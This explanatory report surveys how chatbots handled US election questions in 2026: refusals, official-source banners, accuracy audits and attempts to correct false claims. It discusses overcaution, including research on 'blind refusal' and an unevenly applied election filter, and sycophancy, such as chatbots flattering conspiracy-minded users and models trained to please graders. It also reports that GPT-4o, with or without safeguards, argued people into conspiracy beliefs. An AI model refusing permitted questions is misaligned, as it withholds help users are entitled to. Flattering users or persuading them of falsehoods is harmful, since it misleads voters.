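The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’*, which first ran in the New York Times, describes two voters who got recommendations from chatbots that had at first resisted giving them. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her primary ballot in 2026 and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, it gave her both. She wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor, and Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member. The other voter, in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate. ChatGPT resisted until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, then named one.

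The refusal delayed the advice by one message for both voters. It may also have improved their questions, because each ended up giving the chatbot a criterion of their own. But these two cases may not be typical, since newspapers are unlikely to interview someone who gave up after the first reply.

A model generates text partly at random, so it sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing such cases in public chat logs from 15 models to see whether the user sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. He found no clear effect in the other six. The drop was 17 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and about 10 points for the January 2024 version.

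The comparison of near-identical prompts matters because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one model, the gap between refused and answered users was 21 points before adjustment and 3 after. Other users persist, as Taylor did. In one dataset with many repeat users, people tried again for the same thing or pushed harder in 78% of the messages they typed after a refusal.

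These logs come from research platforms, mostly with older models. Kireyev looked only at prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, which would rarely include a question about a voter registration deadline. In the logs, a voter who leaves for the election office because the chatbot referred her there also looks the same as one who gives up.

Experiments have focused on which kinds of refusal people prefer. In 2024, Wester and colleagues tested several styles on about 105 people. According to the summary of that study in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), brief refusals frustrated participants more than replies that gave a reason or offered an alternative. Zheng and colleagues then had 480 Americans rate 3,840 replies in five styles. Participants liked full answers best, even when the researchers had assigned them a malicious motive. Among replies that withheld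 the answer, they rated a flat "I can't answer that" lowest and a general reply without usable details highest. The general reply lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as the flat refusal did.

That last result is a doubtful guide for elections. The researchers deliberately made those replies vague and avoided open refusals, so people may have liked them partly because they did not notice what was missing. A voter who asks for a registration deadline and gets a paragraph about the importance of registering is less annoyed than one who gets a refusal, but also less likely to realise that she still has to look up the date.

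People may even prefer a false answer to none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions with prepared replies. Some replies were true, some false, and in most groups a few were refusals. Participants were more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. When 4 were refusals, adding a reason made no significant difference.

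Nahar and colleagues also tested the common hope that a chatbot will seem more careful, and its other answers more credible, if it sometimes admits it can't answer. They found no such effect. However, the experiment left out political questions, and its refusals expressed a lack of knowledge. People might react differently if a chatbot refuses to say who won an election when it clearly has the information.

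No field study shows what people believe, where they look for information, or what they do after a chatbot refuses to answer a question about an election or their health.

### Whether silence is safer than error

Without such a study, both sides of the argument over restriction have to guess what people do instead. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit that tested four chatbots before the 2024 European elections, took the strictest position. It recommended that chatbots answer questions about the electoral process only with links to the electoral authorities. It reasoned that detailed voting rules appear on very few web pages and that models tend to invent things when sources are scarce. Stanusch and colleagues likewise preferred Gemini's near-total block to ChatGPT's openness, unless companies could offer another safeguard that worked.

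The case for refusing was strong in 2024, when the Gemini model behind the block got about half of AlgorithmWatch's questions wrong. It is weaker for products that are right more than nine times in ten, as ChatGPT was in the States United test of late 2025. Suppose 1,000 voters ask for a registration deadline and a chatbot would give 50 of them the wrong date. If it refuses instead, perhaps 800 look elsewhere, of whom 16 find a wrong date, and 200 give up. Refusing would spare 34 people a wrong date but leave 200 with no date, who could miss the deadline just as easily as people given the wrong one.

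Opponents of restriction say it sends people to worse sources. NPR's July test also covered ordinary search engines, and counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story. By that measure, chatbots failed less often than search results, while the AI summaries above the results failed more often. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use a search engine, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. The objection is stronger for propaganda than for voting procedure, where the first search result may well be the election office's website.

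The free-expression objection holds that a company should not block a lawful question whose answer is public, whether or not the chatbot would answer it accurately. Refusals also carry moral judgments, which a model may apply indiscriminately. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help anyone get around a rule, even when the rule is unjust or absurd. A refusal can hide political bias as well. If a filter blocked questions about one party's candidates more often than another's, a voter would see only a polite message. AlgorithmWatch needed hundreds of prompts to find out how unevenly Copilot's filter worked.

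Bernard doubts that refusals are a sign of bias and thinks the charge makes sense mainly within a right-wing account of "free speech" and "censorship", supported by some anecdotes. Defenders of restriction can add that a chatbot's refusal closes only one source, since the user can still open a search engine. These replies are fair if the restriction is even-handed and other sources are open, but Copilot's filter was not even-handed in 2024.

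In China, the second condition fails. The government's 2023 rules for public chatbots forbid content that it regards as a threat to state power or national unity. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular around the world in early 2025, it declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The sort of filter that Google used for elections can produce the same kind of stock message, but here the message suppresses a true account of a historical event. Users in China who try a domestic search engine encounter the same censorship.

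A state can influence a chatbot's answer even when the chatbot does not refuse a question. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked chatbots about China's government and leaders in Chinese and English. The answers in Chinese were more favourable, apparently because the models had learned from government-controlled media.

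## Pointing users to official information

A company can send voters to an official source instead of refusing their election questions or leaving the answers entirely to the model. In January 2024, OpenAI promised to direct people with questions about voting to CanIVote.org. Proof News reported that none of the GPT-4 answers from the Columbia test mentioned the site. The testers had used the programming interface, so the ChatGPT app may have been making the referral.

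By the 2026 midterms, companies were placing banners beside their answers, putting verified data inside them, and linking to election offices.

### Banners, verified data and links

Claude.ai shows users a banner when they ask about voter registration, polling places, election dates or ballot information. For the midterms, Anthropic's banner links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service that Democracy Works runs and keeps up to date. The banner is separate from the model's answer, so it can appear whether or not the answer is right. States United recommends banners to other companies for this reason, and because they keep working when the format of the answers changes. But a banner doesn't correct errors in the answer, so a voter may read a wrong deadline, stated confidently, and have no reason to suspect that it differs from the correct one on the linked site.

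Anthropic does not explain how the app recognises a voting question. "How do I register in Ohio?" is easy to recognise, but a voter who asks whether her brother can hand in her envelope might not get a banner. In April, Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil and hoped to add more countries later. The banner is a feature of Claude.ai, so products that developers build on the same model don't include it.

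Without a banner, a chatbot has to search the web to give a current answer. When Anthropic tested its models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. For the rest, the models relied on training data, which is a poor source for a list of 2026 candidates. The test measured only whether the models searched, not whether their answers were correct.

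ChatGPT includes verified election data in its answers. By October 20, 2026, OpenAI had connected it to Democracy Works' election records for the United States, in multiple languages. When users ask about registration, deadlines or voting locations, ChatGPT gives the relevant information with links to official sources. Democracy Works compiles the records with state and local election officials and monitors changes throughout the election period. The Associated Press supplies live vote counts for the United States and Brazil once the polls close.

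Taking the deadline from a maintained record should prevent more errors than a banner, because the model doesn't have to predict the date. OpenAI doesn't say whether users see the record as Democracy Works wrote it or the model's paraphrase. A paraphrase might prevent fewer errors, since it could omit an exception.

OpenAI's data also has gaps. The company's description of it covers how to vote and who is winning, but does not mention lists of candidates. Brazilians get vote counts but not information on how to vote, and people in most other countries get only web search with source links. OpenAI describes both connections as features of ChatGPT, so a developer who uses its models elsewhere would have to get the data separately.

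Google's AI search products also use Democracy Works' data, so three of the largest AI companies depend on the same nonprofit for U.S. voting information. A mistake in its records could reach users of all three.

A chatbot with web search can link to an election office without a partnership, in any country where the office has a website. The office maintains the page, but whether users see it depends on the model or the search system. Keeping pages current takes staff time. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers held days before the midterms. Research presented there found that election officials need more money and expertise, and better coordination with AI companies.

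### How often voters get the official link

States United measured how often ChatGPT and Google's AI send voters to their state's election website. In the first round, in 2025, it asked how to register and when the primary and general elections were. In the second, in early 2026, it added questions about polling places, mail ballots, candidates and vote counting. Testers used ChatGPT without logging in, Google in a private browser window, and Google with an account that had a history of visiting election-sceptical sites.

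The error rate fell to zero in the second round. Easier questions are unlikely to explain the drop, because that round covered a wider range of questions, though in fewer states.

The results for referrals were worse. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 39.4% of its answers, and Google in 55.6% of its written summaries. States United summarises this as less than half the time, which is true only of ChatGPT.

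Referrals were much more common when the voter asked for the closest polling place. ChatGPT then mentioned the state site 88.2% of the time, compared with 33.6% for all other questions. Google's summaries always mentioned it for polling places and half the time for everything else. According to States United, the chatbot doesn't know the voter's address and has to refer her to the state's lookup tool. If so, the chatbots were referring people mainly when they could not answer the question themselves. ChatGPT now has data on voting locations, which removes that reason for referrals, and its users depend on OpenAI to keep adding the official links.

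In February, Google replaced many of its summaries with lists of links. States United recorded a referral rate of 0% for the lists because they had no text recommending official pages, but that figure understates how useful the lists were. In a private browser window, they contained an average of 1.6 links to state government pages. A voter could reach the official page if she could pick it out from nine or ten unexplained links.

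The weakest answers also lacked official links. ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for 88.9% of questions about races for governor, and in nearly every test condition no answer about candidates linked directly to a state election site. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the best thing companies can do is connect users directly to the most important sources, such as the website where they can register to vote.

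### What six models got wrong in June

Even if every claim in an answer is true, a voter may not be able to act on it. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models against this harder standard in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit research group. They wrote 20 questions for each of ten states and asked every model each one once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Five of the 20 were leading questions about disputed claims, and the models refuted about nine in ten of those. The other 15 were ordinary questions about voting, which they wrote after consulting current and former election officials.

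Before grading the ordinary questions, the researchers used official sources to write out everything a voter would need to know. A language model compared each answer with this reference and flagged possible problems. Seven analysts then graded the answers by hand.

In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. ISD says the 12% could meaningfully mislead voters. The share of misleading answers is probably higher, because ISD's grading guide defines an incomplete answer as one where "a voter following it could hit a failure", such as a missed deadline or a rejected ballot. Some of the 16% may only have lacked a useful detail, but ISD does not say how many.

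OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest in English, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. xAI's Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 61% and 66%. Each score is based on 150 answers, so chance could move it by up to about eight points either way. That is too little to explain the gap between the top two models and the other four, but it could explain the order within each group.

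Some mistakes were basic. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3, and in 36 answers DeepSeek described the current election cycle as 2025. Answers from several models suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, although doing so can be a crime in some states.

Other mistakes depended on how the voter phrased the question. Utah asks people who vote by mail for four digits of an identification number, but it still counts a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to other questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check. The models could evidently find the information, but voters who didn't already know about the rule were unlikely to get it.

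Arizona voters had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a signature that officials could not match, but every model except Gemini gave the deadline as five business days, under a rule that a temporary law had replaced. Scores for Arizona were similar across models, which ISD takes as a sign that the current rules are hard to find online. An official link helps in such a case only if it leads to the temporary rule. In Ohio, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was available and some models handled it much better than others.

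Linking mostly to official pages was neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations for ordinary questions but only 38% of Gemini's, yet the two models scored almost equally well. Citing no source at all was a much stronger sign of a poor answer. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model had not searched the web.

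### Spanish answers and the limits of the test

In Spanish, 55% of the answers to the same ordinary questions were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 again did best, at 82%, and Muse Spark did worst, at 38%. The share of outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, but omissions accounted for almost two-thirds of the drop in accurate and complete answers. When asked whether people in a given state could vote by mail, the models gave complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Some answers also translated election terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

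The results have several limits:

- **One run per prompt.** A model may answer the same question differently the next time, so a single run gives only a rough idea of its usual performance.
- **Difficult states.** ISD chose states partly for their recent rule changes and lawsuits, which probably made the scores worse than a national sample would.
- **No consumer app for five models.** The researchers reached every model except Muse Spark through programming interfaces. They turned on web search, but the apps' system prompts, filters and election safeguards may have been missing.
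- **A different method for Meta.** Analysts typed the questions for Muse Spark into Meta's chatbot by hand, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

ISD's tests did not include the chatbot apps, and this omission matters most for judging how well chatbots refer users to official sources. Claude's score of 64% covers only the model's text, not the banner that a Claude.ai user might have seen beside it. ChatGPT's verified data was not yet live in June, and ISD notes that its results may not fully reflect Anthropic's or OpenAI's partnership with Democracy Works.

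ISD also found that models whose answers cost more to produce gave more complete answers. GPT-5.5 cost about 17.5 cents per answer and DeepSeek 1.7 cents. ISD concludes that people who don't pay for subscriptions are more likely to get incomplete guidance, but its data do not support this because it tested the free default version of every model, including GPT-5.5.

### Why failure rates run from 0% to 90%

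Forum AI, which evaluates how AI models handle the news, published a far worse result a month before ISD collected its answers. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok failed on accuracy, bias or source selection in 90% of their answers about elections. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Grok did worst, with errors in nearly 52% of its answers, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

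Forum AI asked 3,136 questions about politics, foreign affairs, health care and other subjects, and collected 12,542 answers. Its *Introducing NewsBench* counts an answer as flawed if it contains a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to an outlet that a foreign state controls. If 90 of every 100 election answers were flawed and 36 had a factual error, then at least 54 of the 64 answers without a factual error (84%) were flawed because of bias or their sources.

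The 90% figure is much harder to interpret than a count of wrong deadlines. Forum AI uses its own technology to estimate how a bipartisan group of experts would judge each answer. Checking an official website can settle a dispute about a deadline, but not one about whether a summary of immigration policy leans left. The rule on state-controlled outlets could also penalise a chatbot for citing a Russian government outlet as evidence of what the Russian government said.

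| Test | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| States United, autumn 2025 | Registration and election dates | A verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, early 2026 | Also polling places, mail ballots and candidates | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | Outdated or wrong information | 12% |
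| Same answers | Same | Also incomplete or unclear information | 29% |
| Forum AI, as reported by Bloomberg, May 2026 | Elections, within a test on the news | A factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Same answers | Same | Also bias or poor sources | 90% |

Suppose someone asks how to register to vote in Arizona, and the chatbot gives the correct deadline, cites Wikipedia and leaves out a required document. States United would find no factual error, but it would record that the chatbot had not mentioned the state's website and might separately mark the answer as incomplete. ISD would grade it as incomplete. Forum AI might pass or fail it because of the source.

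The definitions explain only part of the range, since even on factual errors alone, Forum AI's rate is about three times ISD's combined rate for outdated and wrong answers. Forum AI asked about elections as part of a test on the news, where facts change daily and a long answer contains more claims that could be wrong. The ISD and States United figures are more relevant to a voter who wants to know how to cast a ballot.

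### Tests from October

No published test has asked the ChatGPT app the same questions before and after OpenAI added the new data, as a proper test would, but two sets of results from October are close in time.

Gardner audited seven AI products and reported that 13.9% of answers to questions about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Only 5.9% could have misled a voter into a mistake such as missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, as was one in ten of ChatGPT's.

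The verified data inside ChatGPT's answers may not explain its lead over Claude, which has only a banner beside its answers. GPT-5.5 was already 25 points ahead of Sonnet 4.6 in ISD's June test, before the data was available. Gardner published her results on October 26, six days after OpenAI announced that the data was live, but did not give the exact dates of the sample, so some or all of the answers may predate the data's release.

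In Gardner's audit, only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. The chatbots gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A voter who cannot read English may therefore get neither an answer nor an official page she can use.

The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to all the races and candidates at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. Schaul and Duncan (2026) wrote in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships had not prevented significant errors. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

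Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that the chatbots failed to name the congressional district for 48% of the addresses. When they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Out of 100 addresses, then, 48 got no district, about 11 got the wrong one and 41 got the right one. Wilkins calls the 48% an error rate, but voters who get no district at least know they still have to look it up.

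The Post published its results on October 24, so many of the guides probably predate the announcement that ChatGPT's data was live. Even with that data, the invented Senate race might still have appeared, because OpenAI does not mention candidates or races among the information it displays. Claude's banner could not have prevented the Wyoming error because it doesn't change what the model writes.

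A banner helps only if people follow it, and there is no public evidence on how many do. Anthropic has used election banners since 2024, but its April update gives no figures for clicks, and States United recommends banners to other companies without citing any figures. Click counts alone would not show a banner's effect, because some people who click would have looked up the official page without it. To measure that effect, Anthropic could hide the banner from a random share of users who ask about voting and compare how many in each group reach an official source.

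## Correcting a false claim instead of refusing it

A chatbot can respond to a question based on a false claim by saying that the claim is false and showing why, as most chatbots did in tests during 2026. For example, a voter might ask why thousands of extra ballots turned up after the polls closed, when none did. An official link would help her less with this than with a question about when registration closes. She may go on believing in the extra ballots if the chatbot refuses to answer, and it will probably make up a reason for them if it answers the question as asked.

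### What a correction requires

The chatbot first has to detect the false premise, which the user takes for granted in the question. This is harder when the premise is incidental to what the user wants to know. Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". The allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the error.

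The chatbot also needs evidence to correct a false claim. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that relied only on their built-in knowledge scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 out of 1 on macro F1, which averages performance across the possible verdicts on a claim. Extra reasoning before the answer raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, but unevenly. These scores probably understate how well models handle the best-known falsehoods, because choosing among several verdicts is harder than recognising a famous conspiracy theory.

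A chatbot that corrects a false claim has to reject it clearly and keep rejecting it when the user objects. Training can make this harder. If graders prefer replies that agree with them, the model becomes sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear.

In an invented exchange, a user asks why Alder County brought in 4,000 extra ballots after the polls closed. The chatbot searches the web, finds the county's ballot log, and replies that there were no extra ballots. The 4,000 were mail ballots that voters had put in drop boxes before the deadline, and staff counted them late that night. The user answers that her cousin saw the van arrive and that the chatbot is just repeating the official line. The chatbot agrees that a van came, explains that it was carrying the drop-box ballots, and links to the log. It keeps its verdict because one would expect a van full of ballots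 under either account.

If the user had instead sent a court ruling that the log was forged, the chatbot should have changed its answer, because the evidence would no longer have supported it. The rumour in the example is also partly true, as many rumours are. A reply that called the whole story false would have contradicted what the cousin saw, giving the user good reason to distrust it.

### Old conspiracy theories about elections

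In August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonprofit at New York University's law school, published a test of how six chatbots respond to false election claims. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the center's researchers took the claims from the profiles and social media feeds of election deniers. The topics included rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that the researchers posed as people sympathetic to the theories and repeatedly questioned the replies.

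Every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory. Norden had expected some to eventually accept the theories, since earlier studies had found that chatbots tend to end up agreeing with a persistent user. Similarly, de la Fuente and colleagues found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time.

The details were much less reliable. One in three responses had a factual error, and one in three had a broken link or a misleading citation. Half had at least one of these problems, so about one in six must have had both. When the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude rejected the idea and described the checks that make it implausible. But it also said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

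Ahmed calls this a minor mistake, and it does not affect Claude's conclusion. But a suspicious user who knows of a count without observers may conclude that the count was illegal or that the chatbot can't be trusted, and may then disregard the rest of a sound answer. Norden raised the same concern, that such mistakes could undermine the effort to push back.

Some of the bad citations were not chatbot errors. Norden said that many of the broken links led to pages of the Department of Justice and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and that the Trump administration had taken many of those pages down.

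He also reported that the chatbots often praised users for their patriotism and sympathised with their suspicions before presenting the facts. He thinks this is more persuasive than telling people they are wrong. He may be right, but it is an odd use of sycophancy, and a user who skims the reply might remember only the praise.

If a test contained only false claims, a chatbot that disputed every allegation about elections would get a perfect score, even though it would also deny real cases of fraud. Anthropic avoided this problem in its election test by pairing harmful requests with legitimate ones. A similar test of corrections would mix the conspiracy theories with true reports of misconduct and count how many of the true reports the chatbot denied.

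Image tools were less restrained than the text chatbots. Every tool the centre tested produced convincing fakes. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports an October retest of six image generators in which only one company showed real safety improvements.

### New stories from foreign propaganda

Chatbots have plenty of material on the theories the Brennan Center used, because journalists and officials have been rebutting some of them for years. Norden acknowledged that new claims could be harder to correct, but he was not very worried because, in his experience, each election brings new allegations on the same themes, such as untrustworthy mail ballots.

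The July test by NPR and NewsGuard is a better guide to new claims because its false stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The six chatbots tested corrected foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question along the lines of "did this happen?" and a leading one that assumed it had, for 30 questions in all.

To count as a correction, an answer had to challenge the claim at the beginning, analyse the claim or its sourcing accurately somewhere, and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". The scorers did not check every sentence, so an answer like Claude's about the party observers could have counted as a correction.

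One of the leading questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise. Meta AI did worse when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. The claim came from a fake video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and it repeated this at the end. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have seen the propaganda attributed to *Le Point* without that caveat.

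The AI summaries above search results corrected the stories more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and was right on most of them. Microsoft Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to correct the story. DuckDuckGo's summaries fell between the two on both measures.

The standard for ordinary search was lenient, because a page of results passed if it had a single good link, which users may not click on. The chatbots still did better than the search results, but the AI summaries did worse, so users would have been safer skipping the summaries for these questions.

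Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. Rarity is a fair point when estimating how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, but it has little bearing on what happens to someone who has just seen the monastery story and wants to check it. Microsoft encouraged users to review the sources, and the failed questions that NPR shared with it no longer produce a summary. In effect, Microsoft replaced a poor correction with a topic restriction for those questions.

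The age of a claim may matter less than what other people have written about it. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, which is close to what researchers call a data void. He and others also found that models may do much better once their training data includes fact-checking articles. NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 stories in the July test. A new rumour that nobody has checked would probably be harder to correct.

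Products also differ in how they handle the same material. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit tested each chatbot on the same claims, with 30 answers per chatbot. The Decoder reported that Claude repeated the false claim in 10% of its answers (three), Gemini in about 17%, ChatGPT and Meta AI in 40%, and Inflection's chatbot in about 57% (17). Good evidence must have existed on most of these claims, or Claude could not have done so well. Other chatbots either did not find it or gave it too little weight.

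A user can sometimes get a better answer by asking again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks chatbots to look at the evidence and sources again, and that the second answer is usually better. His request differs from the pressure in the Brennan Center's test because it doesn't tell the chatbot which answer he wants.

### Fake images and miscaptioned videos

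The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reached a much gloomier conclusion in late August. Over five months, it asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about claims circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as genuine. Grok also said an AI-generated video of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, was real.

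Although these claims were new, the errors are weak evidence that chatbots can correct only old claims, because most involved pictures or videos, whereas NPR and NewsGuard asked their questions in text. Chatbots are poor at recognising AI-generated images, old or new. In the Brennan Center's tests, most failed to identify even their own pictures as AI-generated. A California law that took effect in August requires companies to put digital labels in such images, but most chatbots don't look for them, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). Norden said that Gemini had begun to read the labels and was doing better as a result.

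Several errors continued after Full Fact had published an article with the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, and Grok still accepted the human chain. This suggests that a lack of written evidence was not the only problem. A chatbot may not connect an uploaded picture with an article about it, since the user's question might contain none of the words needed to find the article in a search.

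Some of the errors did involve plain text. Grok denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales, and at one point denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact check appeared. A chatbot that tends to flag viral videos as fake can also mislead people about real ones.

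Full Fact listed mistakes, so its findings can't be compared directly with the three-quarters success rate in the NPR test. Still, the two together suggest that a claim's age explains less than it first seems to, because chatbots corrected most of the recent stories when the question was in text and a fact check existed. A tester could separate the effects of age and format by giving the same chatbots old and new false claims, each presented both as text and as an image.

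### Whether corrections change minds

A correct reply may still fail to persuade anyone. Psychologists used to worry that corrections could strengthen belief in a false claim by repeating it. Researchers have since questioned how often that happens. A better-established problem is that people may keep relying on a false claim after seeing it corrected.

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can do better than refuse is an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, addressing the reasons each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In 2025, Boissin and colleagues found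 that such conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments matter more than any special trust in machines.

Elections are a harder case because beliefs about fraud are tied to party loyalty. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings written by OpenAI's GPT-4o on 5,432 registered American voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people see it in full. About nine in ten participants discussed the warnings with a chatbot, and the rest read them as an article. A control group got AI-written material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote.

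Everyone then read two published articles that spread rumours, either about noncitizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. Afterwards, they rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10. The average rating before the experiment had been about 4.7, ranging from 2.5 among Democrats to 7 among Republicans.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Effect straight away | Effect after the election |
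|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the rumours in the warning | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Agreement with rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The first effect is about 7% of the starting level. More than half of it came from preventing a rise, because agreement rose by 0.19 points in the control group after people read the rumours and fell by 0.13 among those who had been warned. When 81% of the participants answered again one to three weeks later, the effect was 0.20 points. The margin of error runs from about 0.05 to 0.35, so the effect may have mostly faded or hardly changed.

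The warnings also reduced belief in rumours they had not mentioned, by at least as much. Linegar and colleagues take this as evidence of broader resistance to election rumours. People may have learned something general about how officials check voter rolls and ballots. They might also have become warier of any claim about fraud, including true ones, but the experiment included no true claims and so could not test this.

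Confidence in the national count rose slightly at first, but the effect was no longer detectable after the election, when people knew who had won. Donald Trump's victory raised Republicans' confidence relative to other voters' by about one point, several times the effect of any warning.

The article seemed to reduce belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, but only 624 people were in the article group, too few to detect a small difference. Still, if most of the benefit comes from the information, a company could get much of that benefit from a short, well-written explanation, without drawing people into a long argument.

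These effects are much smaller than the 20% found in 2024, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Costello, Pennycook and Rand chose people who already believed a theory and let the model tailor its arguments freely. Linegar and colleagues recruited voters in general, including many who had little belief in the rumours to begin with, and had the chatbot follow a script. The timing also differed. Users have normally heard a rumour before they discuss it with a chatbot, so the earlier experiment is closer to what happens when someone asks about a claim they already believe.

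In both experiments, researchers assigned people to a conversation they might never have started themselves. A committed believer may not ask a chatbot at all, or may leave after its first objection. In the election experiment, the effects were stronger among people who had engaged with the material, but these people may also have been easier to persuade.

### Persuading people of falsehoods

A chatbot persuasive enough to correct false beliefs could also spread them. Costello and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). They had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them, and told it to argue either for or against the theory. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. The standard version had very similar effects, so OpenAI's safeguards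 did little to prevent the model from increasing belief in conspiracy theories. Participants also rated the model more favourably when it promoted the theories than when it argued against them.

A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. True claims therefore have some advantage, but only if someone requires the model to be accurate. A company can add that requirement to its chatbot's system prompt, but this doesn't constrain a propagandist who runs their own model.

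Commercial or political pressure to persuade could make a chatbot less accurate even if nobody intends to spread propaganda. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded people mainly by including many factual claims in their replies, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company that trained its chatbot to win arguments against conspiracy theorists might therefore get more errors like the one about party observers. It would do better to reward accurate corrections, even though some users will remain unconvinced.

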